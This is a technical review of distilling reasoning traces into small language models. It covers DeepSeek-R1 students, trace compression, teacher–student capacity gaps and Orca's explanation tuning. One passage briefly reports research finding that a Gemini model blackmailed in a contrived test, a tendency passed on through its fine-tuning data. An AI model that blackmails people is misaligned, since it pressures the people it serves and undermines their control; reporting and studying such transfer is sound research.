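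On both commonsense tasks, training on answers alone worked better, by 19 points on CommonsenseQA. Magister and colleagues found the same pattern on StrategyQA, where T5 scored 68.1% after training on answers and 67.2% with PaLM's rationales. (Their text gives 72.0% for PaLM's rationales, but their table lists that score for human-written ones.) They suggest that small models lack the facts these questions require. A student that must write out such facts before answering can then be misled by its own mistakes. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the student trained on answers alone also outperformed the teacher on these tasks, so training on the teacher's rationales meant imitating a weaker model.

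Three of the four datasets Hsieh and colleagues used ask for a label or a choice, which a small model can often pick without reasoning through the problem. This helps explain why the separate task appeared so effective in their experiments.

### What changed with reasoning models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models along with DeepSeek-R1, its large reasoning model. It made them by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's own training. DeepSeek had kept only correct reasoning traces and removed those that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The examples that weren't reasoning problems covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks.

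The method is close to that of Ho and colleagues, but the text is far longer. Rationales in 2022 were usually a few sentences, whereas these examples averaged 5,355 tokens and the mathematical ones 6,094. *Distilling the Essence* (2025) describes the fixed layout of each target, in which the trace goes between a pair of tags and the answer follows. Several open datasets use a similar layout.

The students received no reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

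| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 32B, RL only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, a much larger model that did not write long traces, on competition mathematics. It did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

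Distillation also beat RL by 25.6 points on AIME for models of the same size. In an earlier attempt, DeepSeek had run RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and they began to repeat themselves as their replies grew longer. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that it is better to use RL to find good reasoning in a large model and then pass it to a small one. The comparison somewhat overstates distillation's advantage because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but a developer who can download the teacher's traces doesn't need to spend that compute.

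### How few traces are enough?

A month later, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 17,000 R1 traces for mathematics and programming problems. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 to 17 of the 30 problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 44.6% on the same test. On LiveCodeBench, the student rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. The student kept improving as the number of traces increased from 4,000 to 64,000, but 16,000 were enough to raise its average over five tests from 54.2% to 69.4%.

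The result also held with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper form of fine-tuning. A model stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 64, the setting in this study, B has 5,000 rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and 5,000 columns. Together they contain 640,000 numbers, 2.6% as many as W. Across the whole model, LoRA trained fewer than 5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and gave similar results. With 7,000 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, full fine-tuning reached 33.3% on AIME 2024 and LoRA reached 40.0%, a difference of only two problems. With 17,000 traces, both reached 33.3%.

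Earlier studies had found LoRA much weaker than full fine-tuning when a task requires a lot of new knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore take its success as a sign that the student mostly learned a way of organizing its reasoning. This fits the small number of traces, which could hardly teach a model much mathematics that it hadn't already met. (They also corrupted and shuffled the traces to test the idea directly.)

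### The usual recipe in 2026

Fine-tuning on stored traces remains standard for student models of up to about 32 billion parameters. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), the loss covers the trace and the answer together. In experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, this arrangement did worse than making the trace a separate task. Its return makes sense because a small model needs the written steps to answer most competition problems, whereas it can often guess the label of a sentence pair directly.

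The teacher no longer has to be larger than the student. In the default setup of *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Qwen3-4B attempts the mathematics problems in DAPO-Math-17K, and only its correct traces go into the training set. The students have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and train on the traces three times. Most are base models, which have learned from general text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or reason. A 4-billion-parameter model with this further training can therefore teach a base model more than three times its size.

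Leaving the answer out of the training target can make a student keep reasoning when it should answer. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), students trained only on a teacher's reasoning about how to summarize a court opinion often produced more reasoning when asked for a summary. The remedy was to keep the ordinary summarization prompt during training and still compute the loss only on the reasoning.

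### Shortening the traces

Long traces require more compute, both in training and every time the student answers. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, measured what a developer gives up by shortening them. They had two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, answer questions on mathematics, science, medicine and common sense until each had produced about 283,000 correct traces. Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B then each read every question, trace and answer, and wrote a shorter version of the trace that was meant to keep the essential steps. Their versions averaged between 8.6% and 21.0% of the original length.

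The table shows overall accuracy after full fine-tuning on the Qwen teacher's traces.

| Student | Full traces | Compressed by Llama (14.2% of length) | Compressed by Ministral (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% |

Full traces gave every student its best overall accuracy, with either teacher and with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Compressing the traces lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 8.5 points, but it cut training time to between a half and an eighth and made the trained students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. All students trained for a single pass over the data, so those given compressed traces learned from far fewer tokens.

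The losses were mostly larger with gpt-oss as the teacher, although compression removed a smaller share of its text. The original gpt-oss traces were only about half as long as Qwen's, so they probably contained less that a student could do without.

Griot and colleagues also truncated the Qwen teacher's traces to the length of Ministral's rewritten versions. Truncation was clearly worse than rewriting for Llama-3.1-8B and for the smallest student with LoRA. For the two largest students the accuracy was similar, but the Qwen student wrote a median of 316 tokens of reasoning after training on truncated traces, compared with 148 after training on rewritten ones. The truncated traces also usually gave a lower training loss, but that loss measures how easily a student can predict its targets, not what it learns from them.

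Scores fell most in medicine, where the three larger students lost 4.7 to 8.5 points. The researchers suggest this is because medical reasoning is dense with facts such as drug names and doses. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B did better with compressed traces, scoring 70.2% with Llama's versions, up from 67.1%. The likely reason is the limit of 8,192 tokens per reply. After training on the Qwen teacher's full traces, this student reached the limit on 6.1% to 15.4% of all questions, mostly long mathematical ones. Students that stayed within the limit did a few points better in mathematics with full traces.

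Part of the loss may instead come from the compressor giving the answer too early. It has access to the answer while it writes, as the model did in the hinted traces of Lee and colleagues. This experiment does not separate this effect from that of missing steps.

### What a shorter trace must keep

In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten reasoning traces at four levels, from trimming spare words to replacing the whole argument with a fixed template. On mathematics tests, accuracy fell steadily as the rewriting became more drastic. On tests of science and general knowledge, drastic rewriting worked at least as well as light trimming. A general question often has many acceptable explanations, but in a calculation each step depends on numbers from the previous one.

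They also deleted individual tokens, using scores that estimate each token's importance. Two of the three scoring methods often deleted numbers and operators, and students trained on the results did badly in mathematics. When the team kept all numbers and operators, most of the difference between the methods disappeared.

Steps that express doubt and check earlier work made up 30.2% of the long traces and 0.6% of the short ones, but deleting them first to shorten the long traces worked no better than deleting other steps. Long traces repeat and rephrase their main argument throughout, so many different cuts leave it intact.

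Training on shorter traces does not always make the student write less. Lyu and colleagues found that students trained on compressed short rationales became briefer, but those trained on compressed long traces remained wordy. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) also found that students became briefer when trained on compressed short rationales. Pruning 30% of each GSM8K rationale reduced the student's average output from 189 tokens to 134.

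The student models trained by Griot and colleagues learned to write much shorter reasoning, even though their teachers' traces were long. The amount of training may explain this. These students learned from about 283,000 traces, all rewritten in a compact style, whereas Lyu and colleagues used LIMO, a very small set of long traces. The two studies also used different student models and compression methods, so this explanation needs a direct test.

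In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) distilled traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on competition mathematics. When they cut off the distilled model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, it wrote more text afterwards, which offset some of the tokens saved.

After its trace, a reasoning model usually writes a clean solution for the reader. Of the shortened targets tested, the teacher's solution gave students the best balance of accuracy and length, and students trained on it beat those trained on summaries of the same length. A developer may therefore not need a second model to compress the traces, although the comparison covers only mathematics and one student model.

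Where the reasoning is shortened also affects accuracy. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) used RL to penalize excess reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both before and after it first reached an answer. Reducing the text after the first answer had little effect on accuracy, but strongly reducing the reasoning before it lowered accuracy, especially on AIME 2024.

### Can the student do without the trace?

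Hsieh and colleagues' student models benefited from training on rationales, even though they didn't write any when answering. In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati ask whether a small model can learn from a reasoning model's long traces in the same way, then answer directly or after a much shorter trace. They point out that a trace's length is a poor guide to how much computation a problem requires.

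Removing the trace from the target did not work well for Griot and colleagues. Their best student without traces, Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA, scored 78.1%, compared with 86.2% with full traces. After full fine-tuning, the same model scored 55.0% and hit the token limit on nearly every question. The researchers suspect that base models need a different training setup to learn to answer directly. Heddaya and colleagues instead shortened the trace gradually during training. This had worked on simple tasks but helped little on competition problems, whose traces are long and varied.

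Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, give the student part of the rationale as input. A frozen copy of the model first writes a full trace and an answer. The student then reads the question and the beginning of that trace, cut at a random point. Training moves the student's probabilities for the answer toward those of the frozen copy, which has read the whole trace. The loss covers only the answer.

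With its reasoning cut off after 128 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 26.3% on GSM8K before this training and 63.5% after it. With up to 8,192 tokens, its score barely changed (94.5% before and 93.6% after). The method worked less well on Dolci Math, a harder set on which long traces had helped the model much more before this training. Accuracy there fell from 34.2% to 24.2% with the 8,192-token limit.

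## Which rationales can a small model learn from?

A small model fine-tuned on stored traces sometimes performs better when the traces come from a weaker teacher rather than the strongest one available. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reported that students of up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers. They did better with shorter, simpler rationales.

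Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, looked for the pattern in 55 teacher-student pairs. Eleven reasoning models each wrote traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the study trained five base models on each set of traces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests for some of the pairs.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student: Qwen3-14B | Student: Llama-3.1-8B | Student: Qwen2.5-3B |
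|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 27.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 26.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 33.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 was a better teacher than Qwen3-8B for the largest student but a worse one for the smallest. Neither size nor model family reliably predicted which teacher would work best. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 23.7% with traces from Nemotron-Super, which is built from Llama, and did better with several Qwen teachers.

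### How a few tokens can dominate the loss

One proposed explanation is that a strong teacher's text contains a few tokens that the student would almost never write. Because the loss adds up negative log-probabilities, these tokens can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose that a trace for the carpet problem contains the step "Evidently area = 11 × 15 = 165", and that the student gives its tokens these (invented) probabilities:

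| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently | 0.001 | −6.91 | 81% |
| area | 0.5 | −0.69 | 8% |
| = | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1% |
| 11 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1% |
| × | 0.8 | −0.22 | 3% |
| 15 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1% |
| = | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1% |
| 165 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 4% |

The total loss is 8.5, and most of it comes from the choice of opening word. If the step opened with "So", which has a probability of 0.3, the total would be 2.8 and the mathematics would be the same.

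The word's share of the loss overstates its effect on training, though. A model computes a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes the target token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This value is 0.999 for "Evidently" and totals 1.3 for the other seven tokens, so the word accounts for 43% of the total push on the target tokens' scores.

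In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the training traces included hints from another model. The untrained student assigned the hint tokens, on average, a sixth of the probability it assigned the rest of the text. The hints made up only 3.5% to 4.6% of the tokens but a fifth to a quarter of the initial loss.

Earlier work reduced the training weight of tokens at "confident conflicts", where the student is nearly certain of a token other than the target. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) argues that such selective weighting can widen the mismatch between the teacher's text, which the student trains on, and the text the student writes when in use.

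On-policy distillation has the opposite problem. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) shows that on-policy updates change a token's probability in proportion to that probability, so a near-zero probability barely rises even when the teacher favors the token. A useful step that the student almost never writes could therefore be disruptive in supervised fine-tuning and nearly impossible to learn on-policy.

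### Keeping a trace probable for the student

*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) tested this explanation by changing how the traces are generated. In its method, reverse speculative decoding, the teacher samples each token. If the student gives that token a probability of at least 1%, it stays. Otherwise the student samples a replacement, and the teacher continues from there. A filter then removes traces with wrong answers.

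The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model. The problems came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard questions with traces by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500.

| Training traces | Tokens below 1% for the student | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.95% |
| DeepSeek-R1's | 6.70% | 20.64% |
| 7B teacher's | 2.98% | 20.34% |
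| Student's own | 0.00% | 25.80% |
| Student draws, teacher can replace | 0.72% | 20.88% |
| Teacher draws, student can replace below 0.3% | 2.02% | 24.45% |
| Teacher draws, student can replace below 1% | 0.09% | 27.21% |

Kim and colleagues report a relative loss of 20.5% (5.3 percentage points) with R1's traces and a relative gain of 4.9% (1.3 percentage points) with their own. With the 1% threshold, the student replaced only 0.64% of the tokens.

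The share of improbable tokens doesn't fully explain the scores. R1's traces had more than twice the share of the 7B teacher's but did no more harm, and traces with a share of only 0.72% did almost as much harm. More than half of the loss with R1's traces came from GPQA-Diamond, where the score fell from 24.75% to 12.88%. Guessing on this four-choice test gives 25%, so the student probably often failed to give a usable answer. The average loss on the other three tests was 3.1 points.

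The length of the traces may be part of the reason. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that repetition caused more than 60% of the wrong responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on long DeepSeek traces. But the 7B teacher wrote under the same 8,000-token limit as the new method, and its traces still harmed the student. The amount of training data also differed. The new method produced complete solutions to only 180 problems, and for unsolved problems, the student trained on the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt.

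Traces made for one student did not help others. According to *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, DAIR.AI's summary of the study, the traces made with Qwen3-0.6B failed on the larger Qwen3-1.7B and on small models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. When Kim and colleagues made new traces with Qwen3-1.7B, that model's average score rose from 39.29% to 41.80%. Repeating the process on the same student made the student worse.

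The summary also includes the abstract of a revised version, which calls the method Interleaved-Policy Distillation and reports a larger gain for Qwen3-0.6B, from 24.55% to 29.72% over seven tests. Filtering the traces or leaving tokens out of the loss did not match this result. Replacing a token during generation also changes what follows, because the teacher then continues from text that the student could plausibly have written.

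*Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026), a different method with the same initials, also mixes text from the teacher and the student. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation from Qwen3-4B, it improved results by 10.64 points for Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 1.93 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The smaller student apparently benefited more from having the teacher write some of the text.

### How much does the gap matter in practice?

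Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, accept that the gap exists but question how often it should affect the choice of teacher. They first repeated the experiments of Li, Yue and colleagues with the original data and code, and also tested the students before training. On five mathematics tests, most of the students scored lower after training than before, so the original comparison had mostly measured which traces harmed the students less.

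Their own evaluation differs from the earlier work in three ways:

- It includes each student's score before distillation, and uses tasks on which distillation is likely to help. These were 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers, given a few worked examples, beat the students by more than 30 points on average.
- Each teacher contributes all its correct rationales. The earlier work had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the extra examples a stronger teacher can provide.
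- Every student is smaller than its teacher.

The researchers counted a task as having a capacity gap when the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. Among tasks where distillation helped, they found a gap in 8 of 11 when comparing Qwen2.5 teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, and in 2 of 10 when comparing two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that wrote short rationales and one that wrote long traces.

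The gap was common when the teachers differed in size. But on sorting words and closing brackets in the right order, the two tasks where the teachers' own scores differed most, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better. That teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples. Most of its advantage disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues limited both teachers to the same problems, so the advantage came mainly from the number of examples.

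This helps reconcile the study with Yang and colleagues' results. Each of their teachers wrote a trace for every problem, so a stronger teacher had no advantage in quantity. The task-level results are uncertain because most come from a single training run and about 100 test questions. Repeating four tasks with three runs each did not change the conclusions.

The number of traces might also explain why R1's traces helped DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which was trained on about 800,000 examples, but harmed Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on 1,000. No study covered here varies the number of traces over that range for a student this small.

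### Can the student finish the solution?

Token probabilities measure how unusual a trace is for a student, which may have little to do with whether the student can follow it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct test called prefix recovery. They show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and have it write four continuations from each point.

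prefix recovery = correct continuations / 12

If the student makes four attempts after each opening and succeeds once after the shortest, twice after the middle one and four times after the longest, its recovery for that solution is 7/12, or 58%.

The team measured recovery for the same 1,000 solutions with three Qwen3 students. They labeled half the solutions robust and half fragile, based on how well the smallest student had done on them beforehand, and matched the two groups by length.

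| Student | All solutions | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 98.4% | 72.5% |
| 4B | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

A larger student can finish many partly written solutions that a smaller one cannot. The gap between robust and fragile solutions fell from 65.7 points after a quarter of the text to 23.4 points after three quarters, so much of the difficulty lay in the earlier steps.

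Recovery partly measures how hard the problem is, because a student that can solve a problem without help also tends to finish a solution to it. The untrained student's earlier success and the length of the solution together explained 60% of the variation in recovery.

The team also trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token along the stored solutions, using reverse KL. This gives the student credit for alternatives to the recorded token. On OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, the 0.6B student gained 4.3 points and the 1.7B student gained 2.6, while the 4B student gained nothing and the 8B student lost a point. The researchers conclude that this training, which takes more compute, helps most when many correct solutions are hard for the student to continue. However, they fully fine-tuned the two smaller students and used LoRA for the two larger ones, which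 could account for some of the difference.

A separate comparison supports their conclusion better. Reverse KL beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.8 points with fragile solutions and by 8.8 with stable ones.

*Knowing When to Teach* (2026) had a teacher model continue a student model's partial attempts. The teacher reached the right answer less often when the partial attempt was longer, even though its prompt contained privileged information. A teacher that grades a student's own attempts may therefore be least useful late in a long, mistaken attempt.

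### Choosing among correct traces

A trace can also be too familiar. Qwen3-0.6B gained nothing from its own traces, although they contained no tokens with a probability below 1%. By contrast, *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that a model that already reasoned well learned more from its own traces than from DeepSeek-R1's. Yang and colleagues found that a trace's average log-probability is a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most probable traces came from Magistral-Small, but Qwen3-8B's traces, which were less probable, produced a better student.

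They propose a measure that also uses each token's rank, its position when the student's options are sorted from most to least probable:

rank-surprisal ratio = sum of the tokens' ranks / sum of their negative log-probabilities

A lower ratio is better. A token with probability 0.05 has a negative log-probability of 3.0. Dividing its rank by that number gives a ratio of 1 if it is the student's third choice and 4 if it is the twelfth. A first choice with probability 0.8 has a ratio of 4.5. The ratio is therefore low for tokens that are improbable but still among the student's leading options. The rank correlation between this measure and the trained students' accuracy, calculated across the eleven teachers, had an average absolute value of 0.86 over the five students.

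Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, use a similar idea to choose among traces from interpolated teachers. They take two 32-billion-parameter models with the same origin, one that writes short rationales and one that writes long traces, and average their weights:

W = λ · W_short + (1 − λ) · W_long

Changing λ from 0 to 1 gradually shortens the traces. The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored after training on traces from each mixture.

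| λ | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (long traces) | 54.1% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 58.7% | 32.3% |
| 0.4 | 63.5% | 36.9% |
| 0.6 | 62.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 38.0% |
| 1 (short rationales) | 62.2% | 35.0% |
| Best trace chosen for each problem | 66.2% | 40.3% |

The last row uses a score that rewards improbable tokens but discounts them when the student gives much of its probability to higher-ranked alternatives. Training on traces chosen by this score gave an average of 47.1% across five tests, compared with 44.9% for the most familiar traces and 44.0% for random ones. About two thirds of the lead over the most familiar traces came from one test, Minerva. The main comparison also leaves out the untrained student, which Kajitsuka and colleagues criticize, so we can't tell from it whether training on any of these traces improves the student.

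Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, start from the student's mistakes. The student attempts each problem five times, and its errors determine what the teacher writes:

- If most attempts fail with the same wrong answer, the teacher attacks that mistake from several angles.
- If most fail with different answers, it writes complete, structured solutions.
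- If only one or two fail, it keeps the correct beginning of an attempt and repairs the error.

The teacher writes five corrections. Among the correct ones, the method picks the one whose first eight sentences after the error are most probable for the student. Zhu and colleagues reason that later steps become easy to predict once the text has recovered from the error, so including them would hide the differences between candidates.

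Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.0% on five mathematics tests with this method. It averaged 77.3% when corrections were chosen using their whole text instead of an eight-sentence window, 76.6% when they were chosen at random, and 75.9% when it trained on ordinary teacher solutions to the same problems. Using one prompt for every kind of mistake lowered the average to 72.9%, so the teacher's instructions mattered more than the choice among its corrections. The researchers picked the eight-sentence window from results on the same five tests, which probably raised the 79.0% score a little.

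### Rewriting the teacher's traces

A reasoning model's trace records its search for an answer, including approaches it abandons. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a second model to rewrite such traces so that they are easier to learn from. This second model takes the question and the original trace as input and leaves the answer unchanged.

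The team trains the rewriting model with reinforcement learning. The reward is higher when the student, which doesn't see the original rationale, would assign similar probabilities to the new one, and when the new rationale leads the student to similar answer probabilities. The reward is zero if another model finds an abandoned approach in the new rationale, or if the new rationale mentions that it is a revision.

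The researchers used the rewriter on the 8,819 of 30,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces that contained abandoned approaches. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics tests and two general ones.

| Training traces | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 70.0% |
| Original R1 traces | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| R1 traces without abandoned approaches | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| 8,819 replaced by a small model's own traces | 51.5% | 70.5% |
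| 8,819 rewritten | 54.2% | 71.1% |

Training on the original traces improved the student's mathematics but badly hurt its performance on other subjects. Rewriting selected traces avoided this damage, and so did replacing those traces with ones from the rewriter's starting model, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rewriter's special training therefore mattered mainly in mathematics for this student. The selection also mattered, since rewriting random traces left the general score at 52.7% or lower.

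The rewriter's benefit partly transferred to other students, unlike that of Kim and colleagues' traces. Llama-3.2-3B scored 31.5% in mathematics with the original traces, 33.9% with traces from a rewriter trained for it, and 33.0% with traces from a rewriter trained for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing dead ends may help many students, whereas replacing individual tokens fits a trace to one student's probabilities.

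### Teachers with the same origin

A developer can also look for a teacher whose text already suits the student. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, using on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades the student's attempts. They call two models same-origin if both come from the same base model. A same-origin teacher is typically the student after further reinforcement learning.

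Students came close to their teacher's accuracy when the two models shared an origin, and the gains extended to Chinese problems and to chains of several problems. Light-R1-14B was clearly stronger than Polaris-7B, but the 7-billion-parameter student it taught ended up much weaker than the one Polaris-7B taught. Only Polaris-7B shared an origin with the student. Students of same-origin teachers also improved in programming after training only on mathematics, while students of other teachers improved mainly on the kind of task they had practiced.

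The difficulty of the training problems had little effect. The student reached nearly the same accuracy whether it trained on 25,000 problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that the teacher never solved, or 25,000 chosen at random. In this kind of training, the teacher only has to give useful probabilities for the student's next tokens, which it can do without solving the whole problem.

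These results may not apply to fine-tuning on stored traces, where Yang and colleagues found no simple rule based on family. Two models from the same family are also less closely related than a model and a further-trained version of it. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) tries to create a closer match by training the teacher toward the student before the teacher writes any traces. Standard distillation destroyed the teacher's ability to reason, so the method instead uses reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the student only at selected tokens.

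## What do explanations add to instruction tuning?

Most of the rationales discussed so far led to an answer that a program could check. But people also ask language models to write letters, explain laws and give advice, and a model trained only on general text often fails to follow such requests. Instruction tuning addresses this through supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of instructions, each paired with a suitable reply. In an example from *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), the instruction is to put the words "the quickly brown fox jumped" in grammatical order, and the target reply is "the brown fox jumped quickly".

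A reply can give just the answer or also explain it. One question is how many apples John had if he had 10 fewer than 20, with the choices (A) 5, (B) 9, (C) 11, (D) 20 and (E) none of the above.

| Kind of reply | Text that the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Bare | (E) |
| Explained | 20 − 10 = 10. None of the choices is 10, so the answer is (E). |

The reply with an explanation, adapted from one by GPT-4, shows the steps, as the longer target did in the carpet problem. But an explanation can also defend a wrong answer. ChatGPT worked out that John had 10 apples but chose 20, arguing that the question asked for a representation of the number rather than the number itself.

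### Why imitators looked better than they were

In early 2023, developers trained several small chatbots on ChatGPT's replies and reported that these chatbots nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then made blind comparisons between the fine-tuned models' and ChatGPT's replies to 255 new requests. They judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

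On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
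| Short ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22% | 27% |

The last row comes from a separate dataset of about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few real examples. These could hardly have taught the student many of the tested facts, so they probably helped it use what it already knew and give answers of the expected length.

The crowdworkers' ratings were high because the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA-13B did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after, close to the 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The best imitator also copied ChatGPT's structure when asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm. It gave an overview, listed differences and closed with a summary. But it claimed that REINFORCE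 uses a separate critic for each action, when the critic is what actor-critic methods add. A rater who doesn't know the subject could easily miss this error.

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which used about a thousand times more text than the imitation data contains. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model how to use that knowledge. If the targets contain facts the model doesn't know, it may learn to guess.

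Models trained to imitate ChatGPT did pick up its safer behavior. As their training data grew, they wrote less offensive text in response to prompts that tend to elicit it, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Bad behavior can transfer too. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced a Gemini model's tendency to blackmail in a contrived test largely to the model that had written its fine-tuning data. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the replies removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts did not.

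None of these experiments shows that explanations fail to teach reasoning. Gudibande and colleagues did not separate replies with explanations from replies without them, and their two datasets differed in topic as well as length.

### Orca's explanations

Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft thought the imitators had too little data and that their targets showed too little of how the teacher reached its answers. They took 5 million questions from FLAN-v2, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, and put one of 16 system messages before each. These messages tell a model how to behave, and most asked for detail or an explanation, such as by telling it to think step by step and justify its answer. ChatGPT answered all 5 million questions, and GPT-4 also answered 1 million of them, with replies about 1.5 times as long as ChatGPT's. The team trained LLaMA-13B first on ChatGPT's replies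 and then on GPT-4's. They call this explanation tuning and do not describe filtering the answers.

The model Orca did much better on AGIEval than Vicuna, a popular imitation model of the same size. AGIEval consists of questions from exams such as law school admission tests.

| Test | Vicuna-13B | Orca-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, GPT-4's rating relative to ChatGPT | 85.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
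| AGIEval | 29.3% | 41.7% | 47.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23.3% | 49.7% | 48.9% |

Vicuna did well with a judge and badly on exams, as Gudibande and colleagues would expect. Orca did well on both, so its training gave it more than a convincing style. It is harder to say whether the explanations were responsible, because the two models also differed in other ways. Vicuna learned from 70,000 conversations, most of them unlike exam questions, while Orca learned from 5 million questions in academic datasets and had GPT-4 as a second teacher. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works when the data resembles the test, and had written that matching ChatGPT broadly would take far more data and more variety. Orca had both, so its success also fits their account.

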